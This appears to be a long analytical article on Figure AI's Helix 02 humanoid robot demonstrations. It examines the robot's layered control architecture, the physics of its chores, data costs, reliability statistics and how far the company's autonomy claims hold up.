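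In its January post, Figure called Helix 02 "a single neural system" and described "a single unified visuomotor neural network" that connects every sensor directly to every actuator. Figure called it "a single model" in March and used the phrase "single learned neural network" in *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* in May. News reports repeated the claim. For example, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* opened by saying that a single neural network controls the robot.

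Taken literally, the phrase contradicts the rest of the January post, which describes three networks that run at different speeds and receive different inputs. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, on human movement and without camera images, so this training cannot have taught Helix 02 what a plate looks like. System 1 also controls the motors only indirectly, because its targets go through System 0.

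The phrase fit the first Helix better, because Figure trained its two networks together. The company has not said whether Helix 02's System 1 and System 2 still learn together, or whether errors in a chore ever lead to changes in System 0. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model and then learned its movements from robot data. By that account, Helix 02 learned from pictures and text, from robot recordings, and from human motion in simulation.

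"Single neural system" is a fair description of Helix 02 on flat ground, where learned networks handle every stage between the camera image and the motor command. Older robots walked, stopped and then reached. One network now sets the targets for the arms and the legs, so engineers no longer need to write a rule for when walking ends and reaching begins.

It is unclear whether Helix 02 performs every chore with one set of parameters, as it was with towels and dishes. In February 2025, Figure claimed that the first Helix did, but "the same general-purpose architecture" in the March post could mean a separately trained copy for each room. The difference matters because a household needs a robot that can do the dishes and tidy the living room on the same day without anyone loading new software.

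The balance layer is still usually trained separately. In LeVERB, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa describe, a vision-language network outputs latent "verbs" and a controller trained by reinforcement learning turns them into movement. The two layers need different training data. A balance controller can learn from falls in a simulator, but a network that controls how a robot handles dishes needs realistic images and contacts, which are easier to record on a real robot.

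The separation also makes those recordings easier to collect. In Nvidia's system, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers, and the motion-tracking controller makes the robot copy the operator's whole-body movements while staying upright. The vision-language-action model then learns from these sessions and sends its output to the same controller. Figure may record whole-body demonstrations in a similar way, but it has not described its method.

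How the layers communicate can matter as much as how well each one works. Luo and colleagues compared an upper network that predicted explicit whole-body human poses with one that predicted a compressed code the controller had learned to interpret. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded 27% of the time with explicit poses and 68% with the code. On the hardest task, throwing a can into a pedal bin, it never succeeded with poses but succeeded in 60% of trials with the code. The researchers think small errors in a predicted pose grew into large errors in the movement.

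System 1 outputs explicit joint targets, so Helix 02 could have the same problem. However, its targets are for the robot's own joints rather than a human body's, so the Nvidia result may not apply. Outsiders cannot check because Figure has not published the size of System 1 or System 2 in Helix 02, the amount of robot data, or any test comparing designs.

### Four minutes in a kitchen

In the dishwasher demonstration, the robot walked to the machine, unloaded it, carried the dishes across a full-sized kitchen and stacked them in cabinets. It then loaded the dishwasher and started it, which a person still had to do for the Figure 03 that TIME's team filmed in 2025. Figure counted 61 actions in four minutes and said that nobody steered the robot or reset anything during the run.

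When both hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. A controller that uses the legs only for walking could not do either. To lift the door, the robot also had to balance on one foot while the door pushed back, keeping its centre of mass above an area that extends only a few centimetres to each side. Figure has not said how the robot came to make these movements. They may have come from demonstrations, as did the first Helix's habit of patting parcels flat.

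Luo and colleagues' results give some idea of how reliable such skills are. They connected a vision-language-action model to their controller and counted complete successes only:

| Task | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a table, put an apple on a plate | 20 | 90% |
| Walk to a table, pick up a carrot | 20 | 75% |
| Walk to a table, pick up a scrub | 20 | 95% |
| Open a bin by stepping on its pedal | 10 | 70% |
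| Put a drill in a box, carry the box to a shelf | 10 | 70% |
| Pick up a can, walk to the bin, step on the pedal, throw the can in | 10 | 60% |

These percentages are rough, since each task had 10 trials. Still, the same controller followed 99% of recorded motions on the real robot, so most of the failures probably came from choosing the wrong movements rather than following them badly. For example, if System 1 aims the hand 3 cm to the left of a cup, the hand will miss even if System 0 follows the movement perfectly and keeps the robot upright.

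The dishwasher run was much longer than any of these tasks. To complete all 61 actions without a mistake half the time, a robot would need to succeed at each one almost 99% of the time. Figure says the robot recovered from errors, which would lower this requirement. But The Decoder pointed out that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. Without the number of attempts, viewers can't judge how reliable the robot was, even in that kitchen. The Decoder also considered it unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout.

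Figure wrote that it believed this was the longest and most complex task any humanoid had completed autonomously. Length is easy to compare, but complexity has no agreed measure, and the number of actions depends on how the task is divided. The video is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a humanoid could walk, carry and balance for four minutes without the pauses between programs that slowed older robots.

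### Small objects, and a dispute about plastic dishes

Figure published four more videos, of tasks that depend more on the fingers than the legs. The robot unscrewed a bottle cap, holding the bottle firmly enough to stop it from turning without crushing it. It took a single pill out of an organizer, where its hand often hid the pill from the head camera, so it relied on the palm camera. It pushed exactly 5 ml out of a syringe, although the plunger's resistance varied. It also picked small metal parts, which came from Figure's own factory, out of a box where they overlapped and shifted.

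These were the first tasks for which Figure showed policies that relied on the new robot's touch sensors and palm cameras. A test with the touch sensors switched off would show how much they contribute, but Figure has not published one. It also has not given success rates or a measured error for the syringe, which would matter a lot for a robot handling medicine.

The dishes, which The Decoder noted were plastic, caused more argument than the pills. Tony Zhao, one of the main developers of the ACT method for learning two-handed skills, asked why Figure had shown the robot only with plastic dishes. Adcock responded with a video of a robot handling glassware, as 极客公园 reported in September. Zhao has a commercial interest because he runs Sunday Robotics, whose home robot Memo competes with Figure's.

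The question was reasonable, because a wine glass can break if a robot squeezes it too hard or drops it, and the household would then have to stop the robot and sweep up. A plastic bowl would survive either mistake, and the robot could still finish the job. Glass is also harder for cameras to locate, because the background shows through it. Figure had partly answered the question in September 2025, when it showed the first Helix loading glasses, but that robot was not walking around a kitchen with a glass in its hand.

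Adcock's video shows that the robot could handle glass at least once. To show that it can do so reliably, Figure would have to publish how many glasses the robot breaks per hundred it handles, ideally while walking. Sunday Robotics has come somewhat closer to publishing such a rate. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* reports Zhao's statement that Memo broke no wine glasses in more than 20 live demonstrations. Memo rolls on a wheeled base, so it does not have to balance on two legs while it holds the glasses. Twenty demonstrations is also a small sample. A robot that broke a glass in one demonstration out of eight would still complete 20 without breaking any about 7% of the time.

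## 9 March 2026: what the robot did in the living room

Figure released the living-room video 41 days after the kitchen demonstration. According to Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026), the robot clears and cleans a table, picks up toys, arranges the cushions on the sofa and turns off the television, in that order. The kitchen job had mostly involved rigid dishes. The living-room job added cloth, a thrown pillow and a spray bottle with a trigger the robot had to squeeze.

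Figure's post listed eight abilities but left out basic facts such as the film's length, its playback speed and the model of robot. The robot was a Figure 03, according to *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously* (Folowosele, 2026) and The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's humanoid cleans living room*. The Decoder reported that this model weighs 60 kg and moves at 1.2 metres per second.

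Blockchain.News' *Figure Helix 02 Humanoid Robot Autonomously Cleans Living Room* (2026) says the video is approximately two minutes long. This may be right, but the article is a poor source. It mentions vacuums and dusters where Figure describes a spray bottle and a towel, and it says the robot has a laser scanner, which is not on Figure's list of Helix 02's sensors. If the length is correct and the robot worked at the same pace as in the kitchen, about four seconds per action, the video could fit about 30 actions.

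Folowosele wrote that the robot worked at a human pace, but that was an impression from watching, and Figure's post did not state that the footage runs at normal speed. The thrown pillow could be used to check the speed. An object takes about a third of a second to fall half a metre, which is about ten frames of ordinary video, or five if the footage runs at double speed. None of the reports mentions such a measurement.

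It is also unclear whether the film is a single take. Blockchain.News refers to an "uninterrupted sequence" and attributes this to a post on X by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla commentator who shared the video. Figure used the phrase "end-to-end", but in robot learning this usually describes a network that takes in camera images and outputs movements, not how a video was edited. For the kitchen video, Figure had explicitly claimed a continuous run with no resets. The difference matters to roboticists because a cut can hide a dropped toy, or a person putting it back within reach. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, Ludovic Righetti, commenting on a Tesla video made of short clips, said that "we always require uncut footage in scientific papers".

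### Where Figure says the run was autonomous

In its March post, Figure does not say that the robot worked without a human operator during this run. The post mentions autonomy once, in a sentence about what Helix 02 makes possible in general. The phrase "fully autonomous, not teleoperated" comes from Figure's January post and describes the videos on that page.

Figure's explicit claim that the robot tidied the living room autonomously came on X. Under Merritt's post, Musk asked, "Autonomously or remotely operated?" Adcock replied, "Fully autonomous." Adcock heads the company, so his reply clearly commits Figure to the claim that nobody was steering the robot. It doesn't establish much else, such as whether someone rearranged the room between attempts.

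Figure has not said what instruction the robot received. It could have been a single request to tidy the room, but the example instructions in the January post are much narrower, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". If a person gave a new instruction like that after each stage, the robot would still be moving by itself, but the person would be doing the planning. Figure says System 2 can put behaviours in order, so one request may have been enough. This matters to buyers, who would presumably want to leave the robot to work unattended.

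### Spraying, wiping and carrying the towel

The robot starts by cleaning with a spray bottle and a towel that hangs from its arm. Before wiping, it has to grip the bottle with some fingers and pull the trigger with another while keeping the nozzle pointed at the dirt. According to a picture caption in eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* (2026), the robot does this cleaning at the table in the centre of the room.

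Wiping is difficult because the robot has to control how hard it presses, while System 1 outputs joint positions. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring. The robot then presses on the table by aiming its hand at a point slightly below the surface, and the force is

F = k × d

where d is how far below the surface the target lies and k is the stiffness of the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 2 cm too low produces 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the network misjudges the height of the table by 1 cm, the force will be 10 or 30 newtons instead. Too little leaves the dirt where it is, and too much may make the cloth stick or push the table away.

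Images show little about how hard the robot is pressing, because a towel pressed with 10 newtons of force looks much like one pressed with 30. The touch sensors in the fingertips could measure this force if the fingers press through the cloth. In earlier work with parcels, Figure found that force readings helped the first Helix stop pushing at the right moment. Figure has not said whether System 1 relied on touch here.

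Pressing also affects balance, since the table pushes back. If the table pushes up with 20 newtons on a hand half a metre in front of a 60 kg robot's feet, the point where the robot's weight rests on the floor moves about 18 mm towards its heels. Friction along the table reverses with every stroke. At 10 newtons and a table height of 45 cm, it moves the same point another 8 mm, forwards on one stroke and backwards on the next. These shifts are well within the length of the robot's feet, but it has to correct for them continuously while bending over a low table. The Rundown Robotics thought the cleaning looked "a bit awkward", but did not say why.

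The robot needs the towel only some of the time. Figure describes the robot unhooking it from the arm, repositioning it to wipe, holding it under an arm between tasks and "whipping" it over the shoulder to free both hands. Each move leaves the towel in a shape the robot has probably never seen, and its next grasp has to start from that shape.

A towel thrown over the robot's shoulder can land off centre and still stay up. A cloth draped over a smooth cylinder stays in place as long as the longer end weighs no more than e^(μπ) times as much as the shorter end, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.3, the limit is about 2.6, so a 70 cm towel could land about 15 cm off centre, with 20 cm hanging in front and 50 cm behind, and not slide off. The soft covering on Figure 03 probably grips better than that. But the towel can still slip off when the robot bends down for a toy, because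 its shoulder tips forward.

Figure has not described how Helix 02's three layers shared this work. Their inputs and outputs suggest the following division, which is an inference:

- **System 2** has to recognize that the table is clean enough and that the next job needs both hands. It then passes down something like "put the towel over the shoulder", without specifying how.
- **System 1** has to find a part of the towel to grip, swing the arm and open the fingers at the right moment. It probably does this without working out where the corners are. In its post on laundry, Figure wrote that explicit representations of towels are brittle and that Helix does without them.
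- **System 0** does not receive camera images, so it cannot know about the towel. It has to keep the body upright while the arm presses, wipes and swings.

The pressing may be the hardest part for System 0, because the human poses in its training data do not show how hard people pushed. It could still have learned to resist these forces if the simulator applied pushes or loads to the hands, but Figure has not published those details.

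The robot also has to keep track of the towel. Once the towel is over the robot's shoulder, the palm cameras can no longer see it and the head cameras may not either, yet The Rundown Robotics reports that the robot resumed cleaning after moving it there. Figure wrote in January that the robot "maintains task state across minutes of execution", but did not explain which layer stores that state.

### Collecting the toys

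For the blocks on the table, the robot picks up a bin with both hands, then holds it while scooping the blocks in. Scooping is much faster than picking them up one by one. At four seconds each, roughly the first Helix's time for a parcel, 20 blocks would take 80 seconds, most of a two-minute video. But the robot can't control individual blocks while scooping. They push against each other, and some may slide around the side of the hand.

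The two arms also have to work together. One hand must keep the rim of the bin against the table's edge while the other sweeps blocks towards it. Errors in the two hands add up. If the bin sits 2 cm too far out and the sweep goes 2 cm to one side, a small block can fall through the gap or miss the opening. The bin also gets heavier with every block, and System 0 has to compensate.

For other toys, the robot tucks the bin under one arm, which leaves both hands free. The upper part of that arm has to squeeze the bin against the body while the forearm, wrist and fingers reach for toys, so the hand on that side can't reach as far as usual. The fingertip sensors can't detect the bin slipping because the fingers aren't touching it. System 1 would have to detect a slip from the cameras or from small changes in the joint positions.

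Toys on the floor make it harder to carry a bin tucked against the robot's side. If the robot bends forward at the hips, the bin tips too, and the toys may spill. Crouching with an upright torso keeps the bin level but demands more of the knees and ankles. Helix 02 could learn to crouch this way from demonstrations in which the bin stayed level. Figure presents the tucked bin as a whole-body strategy for efficiency. It has not said whether an operator demonstrated the technique, but that is the most likely explanation because Helix learns by imitation.

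eWeek and The Rundown Robotics wrote that the robot sorted things, but Figure mentions only putting toys into a container in its list. That requires much less understanding than separating the blocks from the toy cars.

### Throwing the pillow

The robot tosses a pillow back onto the sofa, which Figure calls "a fast, controlled motion". Tossing the pillow saves the robot from walking around the table or leaning far across it, but the robot can't correct the throw after letting go.

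How accurate does the throw have to be? Suppose that the pillow leaves the hand one metre above the floor, moving horizontally at 2 metres per second, and that the seat of the sofa is 45 cm high. Ignoring air resistance, the pillow falls for

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.55/9.81) ≈ 0.33 seconds

where h is the drop in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In that time it travels 67 cm. Now suppose the fingers open 25 milliseconds late, the time in which System 1 sends out five sets of targets. If the hand is swinging upwards on an arc with a radius of 60 cm, it will have moved 5 cm further and will be pointing slightly up, and the pillow lands about 8 cm beyond the intended spot. Many sofa seats are around 60 cm deep, so that is close enough.

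The toss is good evidence that the robot can move fast without falling, but weaker evidence that it is precise. Benzinga described the cushions as neatly arranged, which suggests that they ended up in reasonable positions. Figure mentions the toss but does not mention the robot straightening the cushions afterwards.

The layers probably contribute differently here than they did with the towel, though this is also inference. System 2 has to connect a pillow with a sofa, which should be easy for a network trained on pictures and text from the web. The decision to toss the pillow, which would be wrong for a vase, could come from System 2. It could equally come from System 1, if every pillow in its demonstrations was thrown and every dish was carried.

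The hardest part is timing the release, which System 1 controls. If Helix 02 still learns by regression, as the first Helix did, and its operators released the pillow at slightly different points in the swing, the fingers may open slowly across that whole range and drag the pillow. Figure has not said which method it uses now, but the fast throw in the video suggests that its training either avoided this problem or used very consistent demonstrations.

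System 0 has to absorb the recoil, most of which comes from the robot's own arm. A half-kilogram pillow moving at 2 metres per second has a momentum of 1 kg·m/s. A 4 kg arm moving at an average of 1 metre per second has four times as much, which returns to the body when the arm stops. For a 60 kg robot, this is like a push that changes its speed by about 7 cm per second, much smaller than the random pushes in Nvidia's simulated training. A controller with comparable training should cope easily.

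### Between the sofa and the coffee table

During the run, the robot side-steps between the coffee table and the sofa while still handling objects. Figure gives no measurements, but if the gap were 45 cm wide and the robot 30 cm deep from chest to back, it would have 7.5 cm to spare on each side. Foot errors as large as those of Nvidia's robot would use up most of that space.

The furniture also stops the robot from using its best defence against a fall, which is to step in the direction it is tipping, as a person would. The table blocks a step forward, and the sofa blocks a step back. Until the robot is out of the gap, it has to recover with its ankles, hips and arms, and at least one arm is busy.

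The first Helix set only a speed and a direction, which would not be enough for this gap because the exact position of each foot matters. System 1 had to steer the feet around the table legs while accounting for what the hands were doing. The side-step needs a network that controls arms and legs together more than any other action in the video does, though it is easy to overlook because little appears to happen.

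### The remote control

The robot turns off the television by picking up a remote, turning it in its hand and pressing a button. In January, Figure wrote that Helix 02's movements range over four orders of magnitude, from millimetres at the fingers to the width of a room. This video shows both ends of that range, with the button press at the small end.

Turning an object within one hand is harder than picking it up. Some fingers have to let go and push while the rest keep hold, which briefly weakens the grip. If the remote slides a centimetre along the palm, about the width of a typical power button, a finger aimed at the button could miss it. The robot then has to get a free finger or thumb into position and press hard enough to work the button without pushing the remote out of its grip. If the television uses an infrared remote, as many do, the front end also has to point roughly at the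 screen.

The palm camera should help with most of this, but less once the thumb covers the button. Touch is then the better guide, and the fingertip sensors can easily register a button that takes a hundred grams or more to press.

System 0 has little to do here beyond keeping the body and arm still. There are two plausible explanations for how the robot chose the correct button. System 2 may have recognized the power symbol, which appears in many pictures on the web, and System 1 may have moved the thumb to the place System 2 indicated. Or the demonstrations may all have used this remote, in which case System 1 could have learned to press a particular spot, such as the top left corner, without learning what a power button is.

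In the first case, the robot could probably operate an unfamiliar remote, while in the second it would need new demonstrations for each model of remote. Both would look the same on film. Figure could distinguish them by giving the robot a remote with the power button in a different place, but it has reported no such test. It also has not shown that System 2's latent vector can specify a location to within a centimetre, which is another reason for doubt.

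The television screen goes dark if the press worked, so a robot that checks the screen can try again if it is still on. Figure has not said whether Helix 02 does this or would have moved on with the television still playing.

### "No new algorithms, no special-case engineering"

Figure's main claim about the video is that the company gave Helix 02 the new abilities "just by adding new data", with the same general-purpose architecture as before. By its account, Figure did not write separate programs for handling the towel or the remote control, or redesign the network.

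A video cannot confirm Figure's claim, because viewers can't see what code is running. The claim is more believable for the robot's movements than for the order of its chores. Writing rules for whipping a towel over a shoulder would be extremely laborious, and learning from examples is the obvious way to get that movement. But an engineer could write "table, toys, pillows, television" as a list of four instructions in a minute, and the robot's movements would look no different. Figure's wording rules out such a list if it counts as special-case engineering, which is open to interpretation.

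The claim is also more modest than what Figure had said a year earlier. A diagram from the launch of the first Helix, reproduced by The Robot Report, compared three ways for robots to gain skills. With conventional programming, the number of skills grows with the number of PhDs writing scripts, and with conventional imitation learning it grows with the amount of data collected. Helix was supposed to go beyond both by letting users specify new skills in words. By March 2026, new skills were coming from new data, as in the diagram's description of conventional imitation learning. Folowosele reported that Figure claims the robot can work out tasks it was never trained for, but the March post describes a model that learns from "more examples of the world".

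Even the modest version would matter a great deal for cost. If H is the number of hours of demonstrations, c the cost of recording an hour, E the cost of training and testing, and N the number of robots that can use the result, then the cost of a new chore per robot is

(H × c + E) / N

None of these terms includes weeks of a roboticist's work on each new behaviour. Adcock said the recordings for folding towels took 80 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour for an operator and a robot, they would cost $4,000, or 40 cents per robot across 10,000 robots. At that price, Figure could afford to teach its robots hundreds of chores, including ones that few households want.

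This depends on N being large, so a chore learned in one home has to work in the others. If the robot needs new recordings in every home, N is 1 and the same towels cost $4,000 per household. Helix 02 seems to have been closer to the expensive case, because it used data from the place where the robot was going to work, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). When Adcock (2026) introduced its successor in September, he called starting work in a home the robot had never seen "a harder question".

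Figure also didn't publish H for the living room, though it had given 500 hours for the first Helix and up to 60 hours for parcels. The dates don't narrow it down much. In the 41 days after the kitchen video, one robot working eight hours a day could have recorded 328 hours and ten robots 3,280, and Figure may have started earlier. Some of the skills may also have come from older recordings, because Helix had been handling towels since August 2025.

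If each of the eight abilities in Figure's list took as much data as folding towels, the total would be 640 hours, or $32,000 at the same assumed rate. This is not much by industry standards. According to The Rundown Robotics, officials in Beijing say a single training centre there can produce about 5,000 hours of robot data a month, so it could record 640 hours in about four days.

Getting the robot to do a chore reliably is likely to cost more than getting it to succeed once, and how much more probably depends on how often the owner will tolerate a failure. With parcels, halving the failures took roughly six times the data. At that rate, halving them here would raise the total from 640 to 3,840 hours, and halving them again would raise it to about 23,000 hours, at a cost of more than $1.1 million. Parcels are a much simpler job, so the true numbers could be quite different.

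Figure's spending suggests that data is a major expense. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026) summarizes an interview from February, a month before the video, in which Adcock said he planned to spend at least $100 million on data during the year. He said the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot was task-specific data, meaning examples of one particular chore. Figure later wrote in *Introducing Index* that it had tried buying data, but suppliers could not deliver enough at the quality and variety it needed. By then it had paid $15 million to people who filmed themselves working and had committed to spending over $1 billion on data and computing within a year. Most of that pays for broad pretraining, which many chores share, so it can't be broken down into a price for tidying a living room.

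Even with broad training, the robot still needs examples of each chore. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that even Helix 2.5 learned tidying, bed-making and towel-folding from task-specific data recorded in other places. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 required half as much of this data as Helix 02. Without the number of hours for at least one of the two models, a buyer or competitor cannot use that ratio to estimate how many hours of data the next chore would require.

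## What the video left open

The living-room video is good evidence that a humanoid under learned control can wipe a table, carry a bin, throw a pillow and turn off a television in one job. One success is enough to show that this is possible, however many failures came before it. Nobody could take this for granted a year earlier, when Figure's first Helix controlled only the upper body. In August 2025, a TIME reporter watched a robot twice drop clothes that it could not pick up again.

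If the film is a single take, it also shows that the individual actions were fairly reliable. Suppose it contains about 30 actions, and Figure needed 100 attempts to have an even chance of one clean run. Each action would still have to succeed about 85% of the time, or about 91% if ten attempts were enough. A robot that fumbled half of its grasps could not have tidied the room by luck. If the film has cuts, though, each piece could come from a different attempt.

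Early press coverage was mostly favourable. Folowosele thought the robot handled the clutter well and called the demonstration impressive, but added that Figure had not claimed the robot was ready to ship. Geeky Gadgets called the tidying a significant milestone for "scalable humanoid intelligence", a phrase that also appears in Figure's post. Much of this coverage relied on Figure's account of how the system worked. Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* was more careful, and noted that nobody had independently verified that account.

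### How many attempts it took

Figure did not say how many times the robot tried to tidy the room. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one clean run in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The best clue to p came in September, when Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same task. 腾讯科技 and 智东西 both report that the two had similar success rates, although Figure tested Helix 02 in the place where it had collected the training data. Neither report names the task. Helix 2.5's success rates ranged from 40% for toys to 67% for beds, so Helix 02's was probably in that range.

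A robot that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. The March job also involved cleaning, cushions and a remote control, so its success rate may have been lower. At 10%, Figure would have needed 22 attempts for a 90% chance of a clean run. If each run took two minutes and people needed another ten to mess up the room again, the 22 attempts would have taken less than four and a half hours to film.

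How much the video shows about reliability depends on how many attempts Figure made. If Figure made only one, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would be three times as likely to produce a successful film as one that succeeds 30% of the time. If Figure made twenty attempts and published the best, either robot would almost certainly have produced a successful film, so viewers would have almost no reason to think they were watching the better one.

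Even if Figure made only one attempt, one success is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, because a robot with that rate would still succeed on its first try one time in twenty. If all n attempts succeed, the lowest compatible rate is 0.05^(1/n). The last column of the table below shows how often a robot with that rate would fail if a household used it once a day.

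| Attempts, all successful | Lowest compatible success rate | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 347 |
| 5 | 55% | 165 |
| 20 | 86% | 51 |
| 59 | 95% | 18 |
| 299 | 99% | 4 |

A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long chore. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of success, the robot completes all twenty only about 36% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, that rises to about 95%. But some mistakes can't be retried, such as letting a block roll too far under the sofa to reach. A count of failed runs, with the reason for each, would show how often this happens.

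These calculations assume that every attempt is equally hard, which is unlikely. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies that folded a shirt with a pair of robot arms. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs overall, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. Anyone who knew this could film either policy from an easy arrangement and get a clean run every time. Figure chose the positions of the toys and furniture in the living room, which could matter just as much.

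### Whether the robot had practised in this room

Figure did not say in March where it had collected the training data, but it did six months later, in its post about Helix 2.5. According to 腾讯科技, Figure wrote that its earlier systems had learned from data collected where the robots would run. 腾讯科技 gives the dishwasher and a 200-hour run of parcel work as examples. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, also lists tidying rooms, so the statement almost certainly covers the March video.

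The toys, the pillow and the remote control were likely in the training data too, though this is less certain. Anyone recording demonstrations in that room would probably have used the things in it.

This makes the video weaker evidence of adaptability. The robot had probably practised in that room, with that sofa and that coffee table, and its side-step between them may depend on having learned that particular gap. Practice there would also make it more likely that the robot had learned where to press on one particular remote, without recognizing the power button. Figure had introduced the task by saying that living rooms change constantly and that objects lie scattered unpredictably, so a reader could easily conclude that the robot had dealt with an unfamiliar mess.

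Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes this kind of adaptability as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. The company had a reason to emphasize the point, since it was introducing a model meant for unfamiliar homes, but tests by others support it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from the same starting arrangements after someone reorganized their laboratory. The policy had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but it failed all eight new runs. At its earlier success rate of 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400.

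Nobody has published a test of Helix 02 in a new living room, so it might have lost less than that, or more. PyTorchKR reports that a control policy Figure trained from scratch on data from other places finished only 5% of its toy-tidying trials in unfamiliar homes. Helix 02 would probably have done somewhat better, because it started from a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text.

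Practising in the room does not make the run less autonomous, because a robot can learn from recordings made there and then work with nobody steering it. Most of the physical difficulty also remains, since the robot still has to balance while pressing on the table and time its release of the pillow. Toys land in different places each time someone scatters them, so replaying one recorded movement would not be enough. Helix 02 was not unusual in needing local data. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes dependence on data from the site or on remote operators as a weakness of nearly all the impressive home-robot demonstrations of recent years.

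For a household, the difference is mainly cost and delay. If the robot has to practise in the room first, somebody has to bring recording equipment into the home, demonstrate the chores and train the policy before the robot is useful. Buying a new sofa may mean repeating some of that work. 极客公园 describes Helix 02 as a system that learned to do the dishes in one kitchen and often needed new data for another.

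According to 极客公园, one of the main complaints about Figure's earlier Helix videos was that the robot always worked in a well-lit show home. The outlet's reporter thought the 30 homes in the September videos still looked like well-lit show homes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues list lighting and background among the conditions that can change a policy's performance without a person noticing. For example, a robot that finds a dark toy on a pale carpet at noon may miss it in the evening under one lamp.

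A show home may also lack the kinds of mess that make tidying hard. 爱范儿 gives the examples of Lego bricks on a carpet and charging cables caught in the gaps of a sofa, and points out that nobody who buys such a robot wants to tidy up before it starts. The March video did show loose blocks and a narrow gap, but Figure chose which difficulties to include, and viewers cannot tell which it left out.

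Video is a poor way to tell whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar home, because a robot folding a towel there looks much like one folding a towel in its own laboratory. 爱范儿 observed that viewers usually judge progress by whether the movements look new. The March video clearly succeeded by that standard, since the robot threw a pillow and put a towel over its shoulder, but it gave viewers almost no way to judge whether the robot could do the same in another home.

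### What the robot was told, and who could step in

Particle.news wrote that the robot worked "without step-by-step instructions", but Figure did not publish the instruction that started the run.

Viewers also can't tell whether the robot needed the instruction. If Figure trained a policy only to tidy this room, that policy could learn to wipe the table whenever it was dirty and move on to the toys once it was clean. The video would look the same even if the policy ignored the instruction. A household would notice the problem as soon as it asked for something slightly different, such as putting away the toys but leaving the half-built tower on the table.

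*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a test for this problem, built by researchers at the Toyota Research Institute. It consists of 18 tasks at a simulated breakfast table, with starting scenes so similar that the policy can tell which task to do only from the instruction. The team's multitask models, which had small language encoders, did not consistently beat policies trained from scratch on a single task unless they received extra training on that task. The researchers suspected that weak language control was part of the reason. Helix 02 has a much more capable language component, so it may respond better to instructions. Figure could show this by starting the robot several times from the same messy room with a different request each time.

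Adcock told Musk that the robot was "fully autonomous", which rules out an operator moving its arms but not somebody standing off camera with a stop button. That would be a sensible precaution with a 60 kg machine. His reply also leaves open how often any such person had to use the button in other attempts. A robot that completes half its runs and stops harmlessly in the rest would be much easier to live with than one that has to be caught as it falls.

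In September, Figure published a rule for when an attempt counts as a failure. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that Figure's testers stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure whenever somebody had to step in for safety. Figure gave no equivalent rule for the March video, so a reader cannot know what would have counted as a failed attempt.

Figure is nevertheless more open about autonomy than most of its competitors. In October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for a statement, either in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was working by itself. Three videos had one, all of them Figure's. One was partly labelled, five had no statement, and Token Runner could not check the last. The survey covers only what companies claim about their videos, but critics can at least test an explicit claim.

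The concern about hidden operators has some basis. When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, in October 2025, an operator in another room was controlling it with a virtual-reality headset. 1X openly offers customers remote help with chores the robot has not learned, and uses the recordings to help train its model. A buyer might reasonably accept this, but would want to know how often a stranger would look through the robot's cameras.

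### What a proper test would report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote their guidance because robotics papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Their first recommendation is to define success in detail before testing. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. Observers could disagree even more about a tidied room, for example over whether a crooked pillow on the sofa or a partly cleaned table counts as a success.

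They also recommend that whoever designs a behaviour write the criteria and someone else judge the runs. People who know a robot well tend to set up the room in a way that suits it, often without meaning to.

Partial results also help engineers see what to work on. One policy in their tests served a pancake successfully in only 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Nearly all of its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. A similar record for the living room might show, for instance, that the robot nearly always collects the toys but often drops the remote.

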